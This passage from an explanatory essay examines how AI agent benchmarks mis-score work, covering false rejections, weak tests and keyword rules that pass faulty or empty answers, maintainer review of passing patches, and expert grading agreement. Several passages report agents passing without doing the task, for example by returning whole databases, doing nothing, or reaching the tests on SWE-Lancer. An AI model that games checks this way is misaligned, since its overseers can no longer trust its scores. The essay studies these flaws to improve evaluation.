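The rules lowered some agents' scores by a larger proportion than others', which changed the ranking. Claude lost 24 points and Qwen lost 4, and Qwen overtook GPT-4o. The model judge also put Qwen and GPT-4o in the wrong order. The percentages fit a sample of 78 tasks, which would mean that GPT-4o's seven-task lead over Qwen became a three-task deficit under the rules. That is too few tasks to show how often rankings flip, but it shows that false rejections can distort a comparison even when all agents are graded by the same rules.

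These figures describe the original WebArena rules, many of which *WebArena Verified* has since repaired. In their audit, Gan and colleagues found that the older style of grader also rejects correct work by a much newer model. They ran GPT-5.5 on the 165 WebArena-Lite tasks in four settings. The agent kept structured notes on its progress in all four and received written guidance on how to do the task in two. It could take at most 15 or 25 actions, depending on the setting.

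| Setting | Recorded successes | After human review | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes, 15 actions | 49 | 58 | 9 (5.45 points) |
| Notes and guidance, 15 actions | 49 | 61 | 12 (7.27 points) |
| Notes, 25 actions | 43 | 57 | 14 (8.49 points) |
| Notes and guidance, 25 actions | 51 | 63 | 12 (7.27 points) |

The reviewers changed a verdict only if the final answer or the recorded state of the site showed that the agent had met the request. They accepted harmless extra text, equivalent formats and lists in a different order if the task hadn't specified one. The agent's claim of success wasn't enough. In one run, the agent entered the right dates for a sales report but never ran the report, and the reviewers kept the failing verdict.

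The audit covered only recorded failures, but if every recorded success was also genuine, the evaluator's sensitivity was between 75% and 84%.

The corrections also change the comparison between shorter and longer runs. In the recorded scores, the agent with notes alone passed six fewer tasks when allowed 25 actions instead of 15. After review, the difference was one task. Each setting was run only once per task, so chance could account for some of this, but a developer who trusted the recorded scores might have concluded that longer runs hurt performance.

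### Why strong agents expose grading errors

Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the hardest version of CORE-Bench. It scored 78% when Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, ran it in Claude Code, a different scaffold (the software that lets a model run commands and use tools). Manual regrading raised the score to 95%. The new scaffold therefore accounts for 36 points of the rise from 42% to 95%, and the regrading for 17.

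*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, published by the benchmark's makers in December 2025, reports that the grader recorded ten failures on 45 tasks. The agent was responsible for only two of them. One task had become impossible because a dataset had disappeared from the web. The other seven were grading errors, some of them on tasks that Opus 4.5 had solved with a correct technique the makers hadn't expected.

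The benchmark's makers note that many grading errors appear only with capable agents. When they built it, the best agent scored about 20%. Nadgir and colleagues explain that weaker agents often got stuck installing the software a paper needed, so they rarely reached the point where a grader could reject a correct answer.

Even with a grader that never changes, simple arithmetic produces much the same pattern. Suppose a fraction *x* of attempts are correct, the grader has sensitivity *s*, and it never passes faulty work (a specificity of 1). The recorded failures then consist of the real failures, 1 − *x*, and the correct attempts that the grader rejected, (1 − *s*)*x*. The share of recorded failures that are grading errors is

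(1 − *s*)*x* / [(1 − *x*) + (1 − *s*)*x*].

For a rather good grader with a sensitivity of 95%, 2,000 attempts give the following:

| Truly correct | Real failures | Wrongly rejected | Grading errors as a share of recorded failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,600 | 20 | 1% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| 80% | 400 | 80 | 17% |
| 95% | 100 | 95 | 49% |
| 99% | 20 | 99 | 83% |

About one in 80 recorded failures is a grading error when 20% of an agent's attempts are correct, compared with about half when 95% are correct. The share rises mainly because there are far fewer real failures, while the number of wrongly rejected attempts grows only about fivefold. A perfect agent would score 95%, because the grader rejects 5% of correct work.

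The CORE-Bench figures fit this well. They correspond to 35 passes out of 45 tasks before the review and 42 out of 44 after it. If the 35 recorded passes were all correct, the grader accepted 35 of Opus 4.5's 42 correct solutions, or 83%. At that rate, an agent that truly solved 20% of the 44 tasks would have had about 37 recorded failures, of which only one or two would have been grading errors, which helps explain why the benchmark's makers missed them. In the WebArena-Lite audit, where the corrected success rates were 35% to 38%, grading errors made up 8% to 11% of the recorded failures.

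This calculation again assumes constant sensitivity. Opus 4.5's unexpected techniques suggest that sensitivity may fall as agents improve, as do the data from Lù and colleagues. On each of the three benchmarks where they compare agents, the agent that lost the most points under the rules was one the experts had ranked first or joint first. But an agent with more successes has more that the rules can wrongly reject, and four models are too few to tell whether ability or phrasing habits caused the larger losses. If sensitivity does fall, grading errors will make up most of the recorded failures sooner than the table suggests.

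The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard gives a manually validated score only for its top entry, so using that score to rank agents compares a hand-checked agent with unchecked ones. The top entry leads the next, which scored 62%, by 16 points under the automatic grader and by 33 points with the validated score.

### Two audits of coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a cleaned-up subset of SWE-bench. In 2024, software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original problems, with three engineers on each, and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

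OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular implementation, as with `get_annotation`. In 18.8%, they checked behaviour that the description left out. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

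The 59.4% applies to problems chosen because a model struggled with them, and amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full benchmark. If solving those 82 required inside knowledge and every other problem was solvable, the highest possible score without such knowledge would be 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the 80.9% that models had already reached.

Some models did know details that the tasks left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's later release notes. Over-strict tests therefore lower scores unevenly, because a model that remembers the original solution can pass where a model that works out its own fails.

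OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but later audited it in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

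The faults were of four main types:

- overly strict tests, which require implementation details that the prompt doesn't specify
- underspecified prompts, which leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce
- misleading prompts, which point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests
- low-coverage tests, which let incomplete fixes pass

The first three flaws can make a grader reject reasonable work, but low-coverage tests can make it accept faulty work, so 30% isn't a rate of false rejection. A model can also pass a broken task. One that passes 80.3% of the tasks fails only 19.7%, so if 30% are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through weak tests, good guesses or memory. The total may also be too low, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter let through.

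### Are these just bugs?

A benchmark designer could reply that every case so far is a mistake in a particular grader, and that the remedy is to fix that grader. The repaired CORE-Bench supports this. Nadgir and colleagues found errors in 15 of the original 45 tasks. Seven had grading errors, four were unsolvable, three had faulty or unclear questions and one had a wrong reference answer. They removed or edited the affected tasks, made the grader accept tiny numerical differences and unrounded values, and allowed several answers where several were right. On the new 39-task version, the best agent scored 100% and the next four each scored 97.4%. These agents could not have scored so high if the grader still rejected much of their correct work.

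Better specification can almost completely remove three of the causes, which are problems of wording, tolerance and unstated requirements. A designer can find these by comparing the task with its checks, without knowing what any agent will do. The task can state the file path and the number of decimal places, the grader can treat "True" and true as equal, and the tests can cover only the behaviour that the description asks for. Even so, at least 82 faulty problems remained in SWE-bench Verified after three engineers had approved each one. Perhaps a test looks reasonable to someone who has the original fix at hand, because the name it requires is already familiar.

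A grader that checks only the result accepts any method that produces it, which is why Anthropic advises grading what the agent produced instead of the path it took. This doesn't help when the choice of method affects the result, as in much data analysis. In those cases, the designer can either prescribe a method, which makes the task easier and narrower, or accept that some competent agents will fail.

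Alternative correct answers are the hardest problem to fix. The answer key can include only answers that someone foresaw or that an earlier agent gave, and a more capable agent may find another. Diks and colleagues expect this to happen with their biology tasks and keep notes for revising the grader. Their best agents pass only 11% of attempts, so by the arithmetic above, such errors would currently be hard to notice among the real failures. The airline loophole is another example. Rewording the policy dealt with the two known routes, but there may be a third.

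Some direct evidence shows that more errors can turn up after a clean-up. Nadgir and colleagues built a second set of CORE-Bench tasks, mostly from physics, engineering and economics. They tested 30 candidates with three agents, removed 12, edited 8 and added 6, which left 24. They then ran 12 more agents, studied the tasks those agents failed, and found further errors. As a result, they removed five tasks and regraded a sixth, together a quarter of the cleaned set. Not all of the errors involved alternative answers, since some tasks in the first version gave different results from run to run. They say their analysis isn't exhaustive and plan to keep updating both sets.

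So the designer's reply is right about most individual errors, but that doesn't mean a grader can be finished for good, at least on open-ended tasks. Someone has to read the failures of each new strong agent, but this takes less work as agents improve. On a 500-task benchmark, the grader in the table would record about 405 failures for an agent that truly solves 20% of the tasks and about 49 for one that solves 95%, and about half of those 49 would be grading errors. Checking ten failures on CORE-Bench took its makers three days. They acknowledge that each repair makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. If a benchmark has kept its agents' outputs, running the repaired grader on all of them would restore most of the comparability.

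## Faulty work that fixed rules accept

Fixed rules also pass faulty work. According to expert labels collected by Lù and colleagues, about one in six passes under the official rules was a mistake. Researchers know less about these false acceptances than about false rejections because audits often reread only the failures, as Gan and colleagues did. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) also reviewed only recorded failures, 150 of them from five benchmarks.

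In all the cases below, the result itself is deficient. A right answer reached by guessing raises a separate question.

### Matching words without their meaning

A keyword rule can pass an answer that mentions the right items without confirming that they are correct. Suppose the agent in the best-seller task replies, "I could not confirm that Alder Backpack, Cork Yoga Mat and Steel Flask were the top three." The attempt passes because the reply contains all three names, even though it doesn't answer the shop manager's question.

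Under the checklist by Zhu and colleagues, a keyword rule should therefore handle words such as "not", and an agent should not be able to pass by listing every possible answer. WebArena and τ-bench fell short on both points. On some τ-bench tasks, the grader searches the agent's reply for a required piece of text. An agent could pass 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks by returning the entire database. The required text can also be as short as "4", which a reply may contain by accident.

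Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena overstates agents' performance by 1.4–5.2%. This comes partly from keyword rules that ignore irrelevant content and partly from the benchmark's model judge, which accepted empty replies on tasks labelled "N/A". *Surfer 2* (2025), which describes a web agent, replaced the string rules with a majority vote of five model judges, partly to stop these false acceptances.

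The same weakness affects graders that search a record of events. MedAgentBench tests agents on medical-record tasks, some of which require the agent to add data. According to *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), its grader searches the transcript for the words "POST request accepted" instead of inspecting the stored records, and the environment reports success without storing anything. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws. For one type of attack, its grader searched the database log for a certain command without confirming that the command had run. The grading flaw raised scores by 32.5 points.

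A grader can avoid much of this by relying on better evidence. *SLBench* (2026), which tests how agents follow written skill instructions, uses a grader that prioritizes files and command histories over keywords and treats negated mentions with caution.

### Checking too little of the result

Some τ-bench customers ask for things that company policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking and refuse. The grader checks that the database is unchanged but often requires no particular text in the reply, so an empty response often passes. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent running on GPT-4o scored 35%.

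The GPT-4o agent therefore failed some tasks it would have passed by staying silent. But 38 points of an agent's airline score aren't necessarily undeserved, since the agent may have refused for the right reason.

The table gives the main distortions that Zhu and colleagues report, including one in the opposite direction.

| Benchmark | Flaw | Size of the distortion |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | Empty responses pass when the agent should refuse | A do-nothing agent scores 38% (airline) and 6% (retail) |
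| τ-bench | Replies that list everything also pass | An agent that outputs all the data scores 40% (airline) and 9.6% (retail) |
| WebArena | Irrelevant content and some empty replies pass | Scores 1.4–5.2% too high |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can reach the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench | Test inputs lack variety | Scores 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench | A logged command counts as a successful attack | Scores 32.5 points too high |
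| SWE-bench Verified | Unit tests miss important cases | Scores 2.3% too high |
| OSWorld (Chrome tasks) | Changes to live websites broke the checks | Scores 28 points too low |

The τ-bench and SWE-Lancer figures show what an agent could score without doing the work. For KernelBench and CVE-Bench, Zhu and colleagues applied better checks to real output, so those figures are more informative about published scores.

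KernelBench asks models to write fast programs for graphics chips. It runs each program on random inputs and compares the output with that of a trusted program. The numbers in the inputs varied, but their arrangement in memory and the dimensions of the data did not, so a program that failed on other arrangements could still pass. Some of the required functions also return nearly the same output for any random input. One applies softmax, which turns *n* numbers into *n* fractions that add up to 1, and then takes their mean. That mean is always 1/*n*, so a program could pass by returning 1/*n* without computing softmax.

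To measure the effect, Zhu and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini look for flaws in a sample of programs and write a test for each flaw. They checked the tests by hand, then ran them on a large published set of programs that had already been graded.

Unit tests taken from real software projects have similar gaps. One SWE-bench task concerns seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts, which mishandled missing values when fitting a curve to pairs of *x* and *y* values. In the test data, *x* and *y* are missing from the same rows. An agent's patch dropped the missing values from each column separately, which works in that case. If only one *y* value is missing, the columns end up with different lengths and the patch stops with an error. If *x* is missing in one row and *y* in another, the lengths match but the patch pairs the wrong values.

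OpenAI points out that project tests are written to validate one specific change, not to set a general standard for solving the task. This makes some tests too strict, but it can also make them too lenient, so that they accept solutions with other faults.

### How many passing patches are wrong?

The answer depends heavily on how thoroughly researchers look. The 2.3% in the table comes from earlier work that strengthened the tests for only 10 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for about half of the tasks, in two stages. First, a language model wrote tests for lines of code relevant to the fix that the existing tests never ran. Then a model wrote plausible but faulty patches that still passed, and more tests to catch them.

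The top 30 agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. Scores fell by 14.6 points on average, and the leading agent dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% and fell to fifth place. SWE-Bench Pro has harder tasks without better tests. Yu and colleagues found about as many tasks whose tests needed strengthening in a sample from that benchmark, and OpenAI also found tests with low coverage there.

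But a stronger test can also reject correct work. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the task is to change how Django, a web framework, passes a password to a database program. The original fix converts the password to text first. The original test uses only a password that is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed it, but they fail the new test. Those patches would break on a numeric password. But the task as Yu and colleagues summarise it doesn't mention numeric passwords, so a critic could call support for them an unstated requirement, one of the faults OpenAI found in the same benchmark.

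Yu and colleagues tried to prevent such errors by having a language model loosen any test tied too closely to the original fix. Three models also voted on whether each alternative patch was equivalent to that fix. These safeguards rely on the models' judgement, so the 19.8% probably includes some patches that a reasonable reviewer would accept.

These flaws matter more when an agent optimises for its score, because it can satisfy a weak check without doing the task. This is one source of what *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) calls "unearned passes".

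### Working code that nobody would merge

Even a thorough set of tests checks only whether code works, but a software project also needs code that other people can read and maintain. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared the two standards on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The tasks had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average.

For each task, an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a pull request, a proposed code change that a project's maintainers review before merging. METR then ran tests that the agent had not seen, written by the person who wrote the original solution. It excluded runs in which the agent had found that solution online.

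The agent passed the tests in 38% of runs (±19 points). METR's own staff reviewed one run on each of 15 tasks and found none of the 15 pull requests mergeable as it stood. Only four of them had passed the tests. The reviewers looked for five kinds of problem:

| Problem | Failed the tests (11 runs) | Passed the tests (4 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or incorrect | 100% | 25% |
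| Inadequate tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, linting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Linting is an automatic check for style and likely mistakes. Runs that passed the tests were much more likely than runs that failed to have working core code, but they had the other problems about as often.

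One task was to write a function that splits text without breaking up emoji made of several characters. The human author had written 26 thorough test cases, and METR judged the agent's function equivalent to the human one. But the agent had duplicated a calculation that the project already had a function for, and its tests and documentation fell short. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems. The average estimate for the four passing runs was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the whole task had taken a maintainer.

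With only four passing runs, a reviewer would find no mergeable pull requests about 6% of the time even if half of all such pull requests were mergeable. The reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and METR calls its repair times very rough. It notes that both projects have unusually high standards and that it used a basic agent. The agent's instructions included running the project's formatting checks but didn't mention documentation, so clearer instructions might have removed some of the problems.

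### Maintainers review SWE-bench patches

In a larger study by METR (2026), four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx or pytest reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models, covering 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They either accepted each pull request or requested changes and gave the main reason. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written the code.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treats the rejections as noise in the maintainers' decisions and divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

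After this adjustment, the models' average score was 24.2 points lower under maintainer review than under the tests. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass.

The unadjusted gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 40% of those that passed. Dividing that 40% by the 68% baseline gives an adjusted acceptance rate of 58%, so the adjusted shortfall is closer to 42% than to half. The baseline was measured on 47 patches and could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 80%, which would put the adjusted acceptance rate between 49% and 72%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

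The maintainers' reasons fell into three main groups:

- the patch did not fix the issue or had bugs
- it broke other code
- its quality was too low, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions

Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had faults in their core functionality. With Claude 4 Opus, many attempts that would have failed the tests with earlier models failed only on quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved on quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models.

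METR also expressed the gap in terms of time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when a model completes it half the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. These estimates are less stable than the percentages because the benchmark has a narrow range of task lengths. There is weak evidence that scores also improved more slowly under maintainer review, but the difference was no longer significant when METR included only models that were the best at their release.

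METR gives several caveats. The models had one attempt and could not revise their work after feedback, whereas human contributors normally can. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, although METR told them that the patches had passed tests. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the gap could be quite different for current models.

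The main analysis also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches on 27 issues, and the tests had rejected valid work on only one issue. Correcting for this barely changed the results. But the 31 patches were not a random sample, and one case in 27 is statistically compatible with a true rate of almost one in five.

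The gap varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so the larger gap could reflect that reviewer's strictness rather than the project's.

### A grading error or a narrower measurement?

One can read METR's results as evidence that the tests are wrong. People naturally take a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified to mean that an agent can resolve 60% of issues like those in the benchmark. If a project would have to send back many of the patches that pass, the grader has accepted work that its users would call unfinished. Some of the rejected patches do not fix the bug. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) calls a patch that passes every available test but is incorrect an "overfitting patch", and reports that recent studies frequently find such patches on SWE-bench.

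The opposing view is that the tests check only whether the code behaves as required, and a clumsy patch may do that perfectly well. METR does not claim that the models are incapable of writing mergeable code, and expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Joel Becker, one of the study's four researchers, expects progress to close even a tenfold gap quickly.

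Merge decisions also depend on more than the code. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 79.5% of reviewers said they would probably accept tests added by a human without further explanation if the automatic checks had passed, compared with 61.5% for tests added by an AI. METR's blinding should have reduced this effect, though a maintainer might recognise a model's style. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) analysed 8,106 pull requests and found that some remained unmerged because of workflow or timing.

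A merge also doesn't prove that the code works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged patches that agents wrote to make software faster. Eighteen delivered the improvement, while nine made no significant difference or made things worse. Standards for merging also vary. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects had merged 73.5% of the agents' pull requests it studied, many of which introduced new style or quality warnings.

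The two readings apply to different rejections. If a patch leaves the bug in place or breaks other code, accepting it was an error on any reading, because the tests were supposed to check behaviour. If the patch works but is badly written, accepting it was an error only if the benchmark presents a pass as finished work. *TensorBench* (2026), a coding benchmark, avoids that claim by describing its scores as test-suite pass rates rather than exact rates of task completion. In METR's first study, one of the four passing pull requests was a false acceptance because its core functionality was faulty. The other three had only problems that the tests were not designed to detect.

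Better tests can catch more of the patches that don't work, but they help much less in deciding whether documentation is clear or whether a project's maintainers could accept the code. Those decisions need a grader that can read the work and judge it.

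## What experts judge and how well they agree

Suppose the shop manager now wants a two-page report on January's sales instead of three product names. A fixed rule could check a few figures in it but not whether its advice makes sense, so the manager passes it to a retail analyst. The analyst can grade it in four ways:

- A yes-or-no verdict settles whether the report is good enough to use. It gives a success rate directly but doesn't show what went wrong.
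- A verdict on each criterion of a rubric, such as "states total revenue", shows which parts failed. It covers only the qualities that the rubric's author listed.
- A choice between two reports shows which is better. This spares the analyst from setting an absolute standard, but both reports may be unusable.
- A review of the whole trajectory shows how the agent reached its figures, so it can expose a guess or an unwanted change to the shop's data. It also takes the most reading.

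In any of these forms, an expert can recognise that "Backpack (Alder)" and "Alder Backpack" are the same product, which the keyword rule could not. An expert can also judge how serious an error is. A misspelt heading matters less than a revenue figure ten times too high, which would lead the manager to order the wrong stock. Experts know conventions that nobody wrote into the task. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) sorts the checks that investment-banking work requires into nine kinds. Two of them depend on knowledge missing from the rubric, such as accounting rules about plus and minus signs or the disclosures that an investment memo should contain.

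### GDPval

The best-known benchmark built on expert choices is OpenAI's GDPval, which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. In one task, an account manager has to prepare a price quote for medical equipment. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write the tasks, and other experts in the same occupations to grade the results on 220 of the tasks.

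Each grader received the request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the work and justified the ranking. The main score is how often a model's work beats or ties with a professional's. Each model attempted each task three times and three experts graded each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. Experts took 109 minutes on average to grade a task for the first time, while a professional took 404 minutes to do the task.

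The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review from the research group Epoch AI.

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two experts is one minus the difference between their scores, so it is half if one prefers the model's work and the other calls a tie. Average agreement was 70.8%.

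A win rate doesn't show how bad the losses were, so Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review work by GPT-5 that had lost to the human version. In about 3% of ratings, these experts called the work "catastrophic", meaning it would do real harm, as a wrong diagnosis would. In another 26% or so, they found it bad and unfit for use. In 23%, they disagreed with the first expert and preferred the model's work. In the rest, nearly half, they found the work acceptable but weaker than the human's. GPT-5's losses would therefore matter less to an employer who only needed something usable than to one who wanted the best available.

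### The Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) addressed the employer's question more directly. They collected 240 freelance projects, including product designs, architectural plans and animated videos, along with the work a professional had delivered for each. The projects had taken an average of 28.9 hours.

The evaluators were a mix of subject experts and trained workers. They read the brief, examined the professional's version and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. If the professional's version had small flaws, they allowed the agent similar ones. Three evaluators voted on each project, and the majority decided the result.

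Mazeika and colleagues first tried a rubric for each project. They dropped the rubrics because an agent's work could satisfy the listed items and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design.

When they published the benchmark in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists these scores from November 2026:

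| Model | Projects passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |

Some of the rise since 2025 probably comes from giving the agents more resources. By mid-2026 they had up to 24 hours per project, over 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised drafts.

In the original study, evaluators agreed on whether to accept a piece of work 94.4% of the time. When they compared two agents' work and could prefer either one or call it a tie, they agreed only 56.9% of the time. Most disagreements were between a preference and a tie, and evaluators preferred opposite agents in only 5.9% of cases. Counting a preference against a tie as half agreement, as GDPval does, raises the agreement rate to 75.5%, so the experts in the two studies agreed about equally well.

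### Correcting for chance

Dücker and colleagues had two practising investment bankers independently mark 2,464 rubric criteria as met or unmet, to create a test set for automatic verifiers. The bankers agreed on 92.1% of the criteria. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, makes such figures easier to compare.

In the final labels, 66.3% of the criteria were met. Suppose each banker had marked criteria as met at that rate but otherwise at random. Both would have said "met" with probability 0.663², or 0.440, and both "unmet" with probability 0.337², or 0.114. They would therefore have agreed about 55.3% of the time without reading anything. Kappa divides the bankers' actual improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement:

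kappa = (0.921 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553) = 0.368 / 0.447 ≈ 0.82.

The 94.4% agreement in the Remote Labor Index looks much less impressive after the same calculation. If two evaluators disagree 5.6% of the time, at least 2.8% of all votes must be acceptances, since every disagreement contains one. With 3% acceptances, chance agreement is 94.2% and kappa is 0.04. With 5%, chance agreement is 90.5% and kappa is 0.41. Nearly all the work was bad, often obviously so, and the evaluators agreed that it was, so a low kappa doesn't mean they were careless. But the 94.4% is very little evidence that they would agree on which work is good enough. An agent that passes 41.3% of projects would be a far better test, because chance agreement would be only about 52%.

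Patwardhan and colleagues did not report kappa, because they considered it less suitable for scores of 0, 0.5 or 1, although weighted kappa does handle ordered scores. As a rough estimate, 70.8% agreement would give a kappa of 0.39 for a model that wins 40% of comparisons and never ties, since chance agreement would be 52%. The true value may be lower for strong models, because the experts agreed less about them than about weak ones.

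### Why agreement varies

Vague tasks are one cause of disagreement. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) audited WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on live websites such as Booking.com. One task told the agent to "book" a highly rated hotel when the task's author apparently only wanted the agent to find one. Another told the agent to search for the latest preprints about quantum computing. Some reviewers might pass an agent as soon as it ran the search, while others would expect it to present a relevant paper.

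The revised benchmark has 535 tasks with clearer wording. Each task specifies the website to use and comes with guidelines that list acceptable variations of the answer and any steps the agent must take. Two researchers reviewed each task and agreed 95.9% of the time. OpenAI's web agent Operator succeeded on 68.6% of the tasks, so if both reviewers passed about that share, kappa was about 0.90.

The guidelines plausibly helped, but Akkil and colleagues give no agreement figure for the same reviewers using the old wording. They also replaced some of the tasks, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

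The table puts the results side by side. An asterisk marks an estimate based on the assumptions above.

| What the graders judged | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a web task (Akkil and colleagues) | 95.9% | 57%* | 0.90* |
| One banking criterion (Dücker and colleagues) | 92.1% | 55% | 0.82 |
| A professional's work against a model's (Patwardhan and colleagues) | 70.8% | 52%* | 0.39* |
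| Two agents' work (Mazeika and colleagues) | 56.9% | 33% | 0.36* |
| Acceptance of freelance work (Mazeika and colleagues) | 94.4% | 91–94%* | 0.04–0.41* |

Graders agreed best when someone else had already made most of the judgement for them, though five results from different fields can't prove much. Many of the banking criteria state the expected value, for example that a figure should be within 5% of $102.1 billion. The criterion's writer had already decided which figure mattered and how exact it had to be, so the bankers only had to check it. GDPval's graders had to decide for themselves how to weigh a wrong number against a clear layout. Unclear prompts probably explain only a small part of their disagreement, because graders rated 89% of them as well specified.

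Experts who agree on most criteria can also disagree on the overall result. The banking rubrics have about 100 criteria each, so two bankers who disagree on 7.9% of them will differ on about eight per task. If the criteria count equally, the bankers' total scores will differ by about eight points at most, and by less if the disagreements go in both directions. But if an agent had to meet every criterion to pass, a disagreement over one criterion could determine whether it passes.

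A benchmark designer can raise agreement between reviewers by asking a narrower question, but this makes the test somewhat less realistic. Under the revised WebVoyager rules, an agent fails if it finds a suitable lasagne recipe on the wrong website. Two reviewers can easily agree on whether the agent used the right website, but many people looking for a lasagne recipe would accept one from another site.

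### What experts can miss

Experts may overlook weak content when it is presented well. Brand and Burnham object that GDPval's developers say little about how they got experts to judge as paying customers would, rather than by superficial features. Presentation did affect the results. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and was especially strong in formatting and slide layout, whereas GPT-5 stood out for accuracy and lost mainly because of formatting errors. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a longer prompt that told it to check its files for layout faults, its win rate rose by 5 points.

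This does not quite show that experts mistook polish for quality. The prompt also told the model to check that its work was correct, and a client has good reason to reject a PDF with black squares in the text, a fault that had affected over half of GPT-5's PDFs. For Claude, Gemini and Grok, the most common reason for losing was failing to follow instructions, so the graders were clearly reading the content too. A direct test would give experts plain and polished versions of the same content.

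Style can also undermine a blind comparison. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not edit the text, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. An expert who recognised a model, or just machine writing, could have graded the work by reputation.

Evaluators may also judge too quickly. Those for the Remote Labor Index had a suggested limit of 20 minutes and took 11.4 minutes on average to judge projects that had taken professionals more than a day. GDPval's graders spent almost ten times as long on shorter tasks. The Remote Labor Index's limit was reasonable in 2025 because many files were corrupt or incomplete, and evaluators could stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw.

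Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every piece of work that evaluators had accepted, and two of them regraded a random sample of 50 projects to look for wrongful rejections. They found none, and calculate with 95% confidence that evaluators wrongly rejected at most 5.8% of the work. The best agent's score was only 2.5%, so correcting errors at that rate would have more than tripled it. A random sample of 50 would also have contained only one or two acceptable pieces of work, far too few to measure how reliably evaluators recognise acceptable work. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents improve, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time. Brand and Burnham note that the reports on later rounds did not state how many judges took part.

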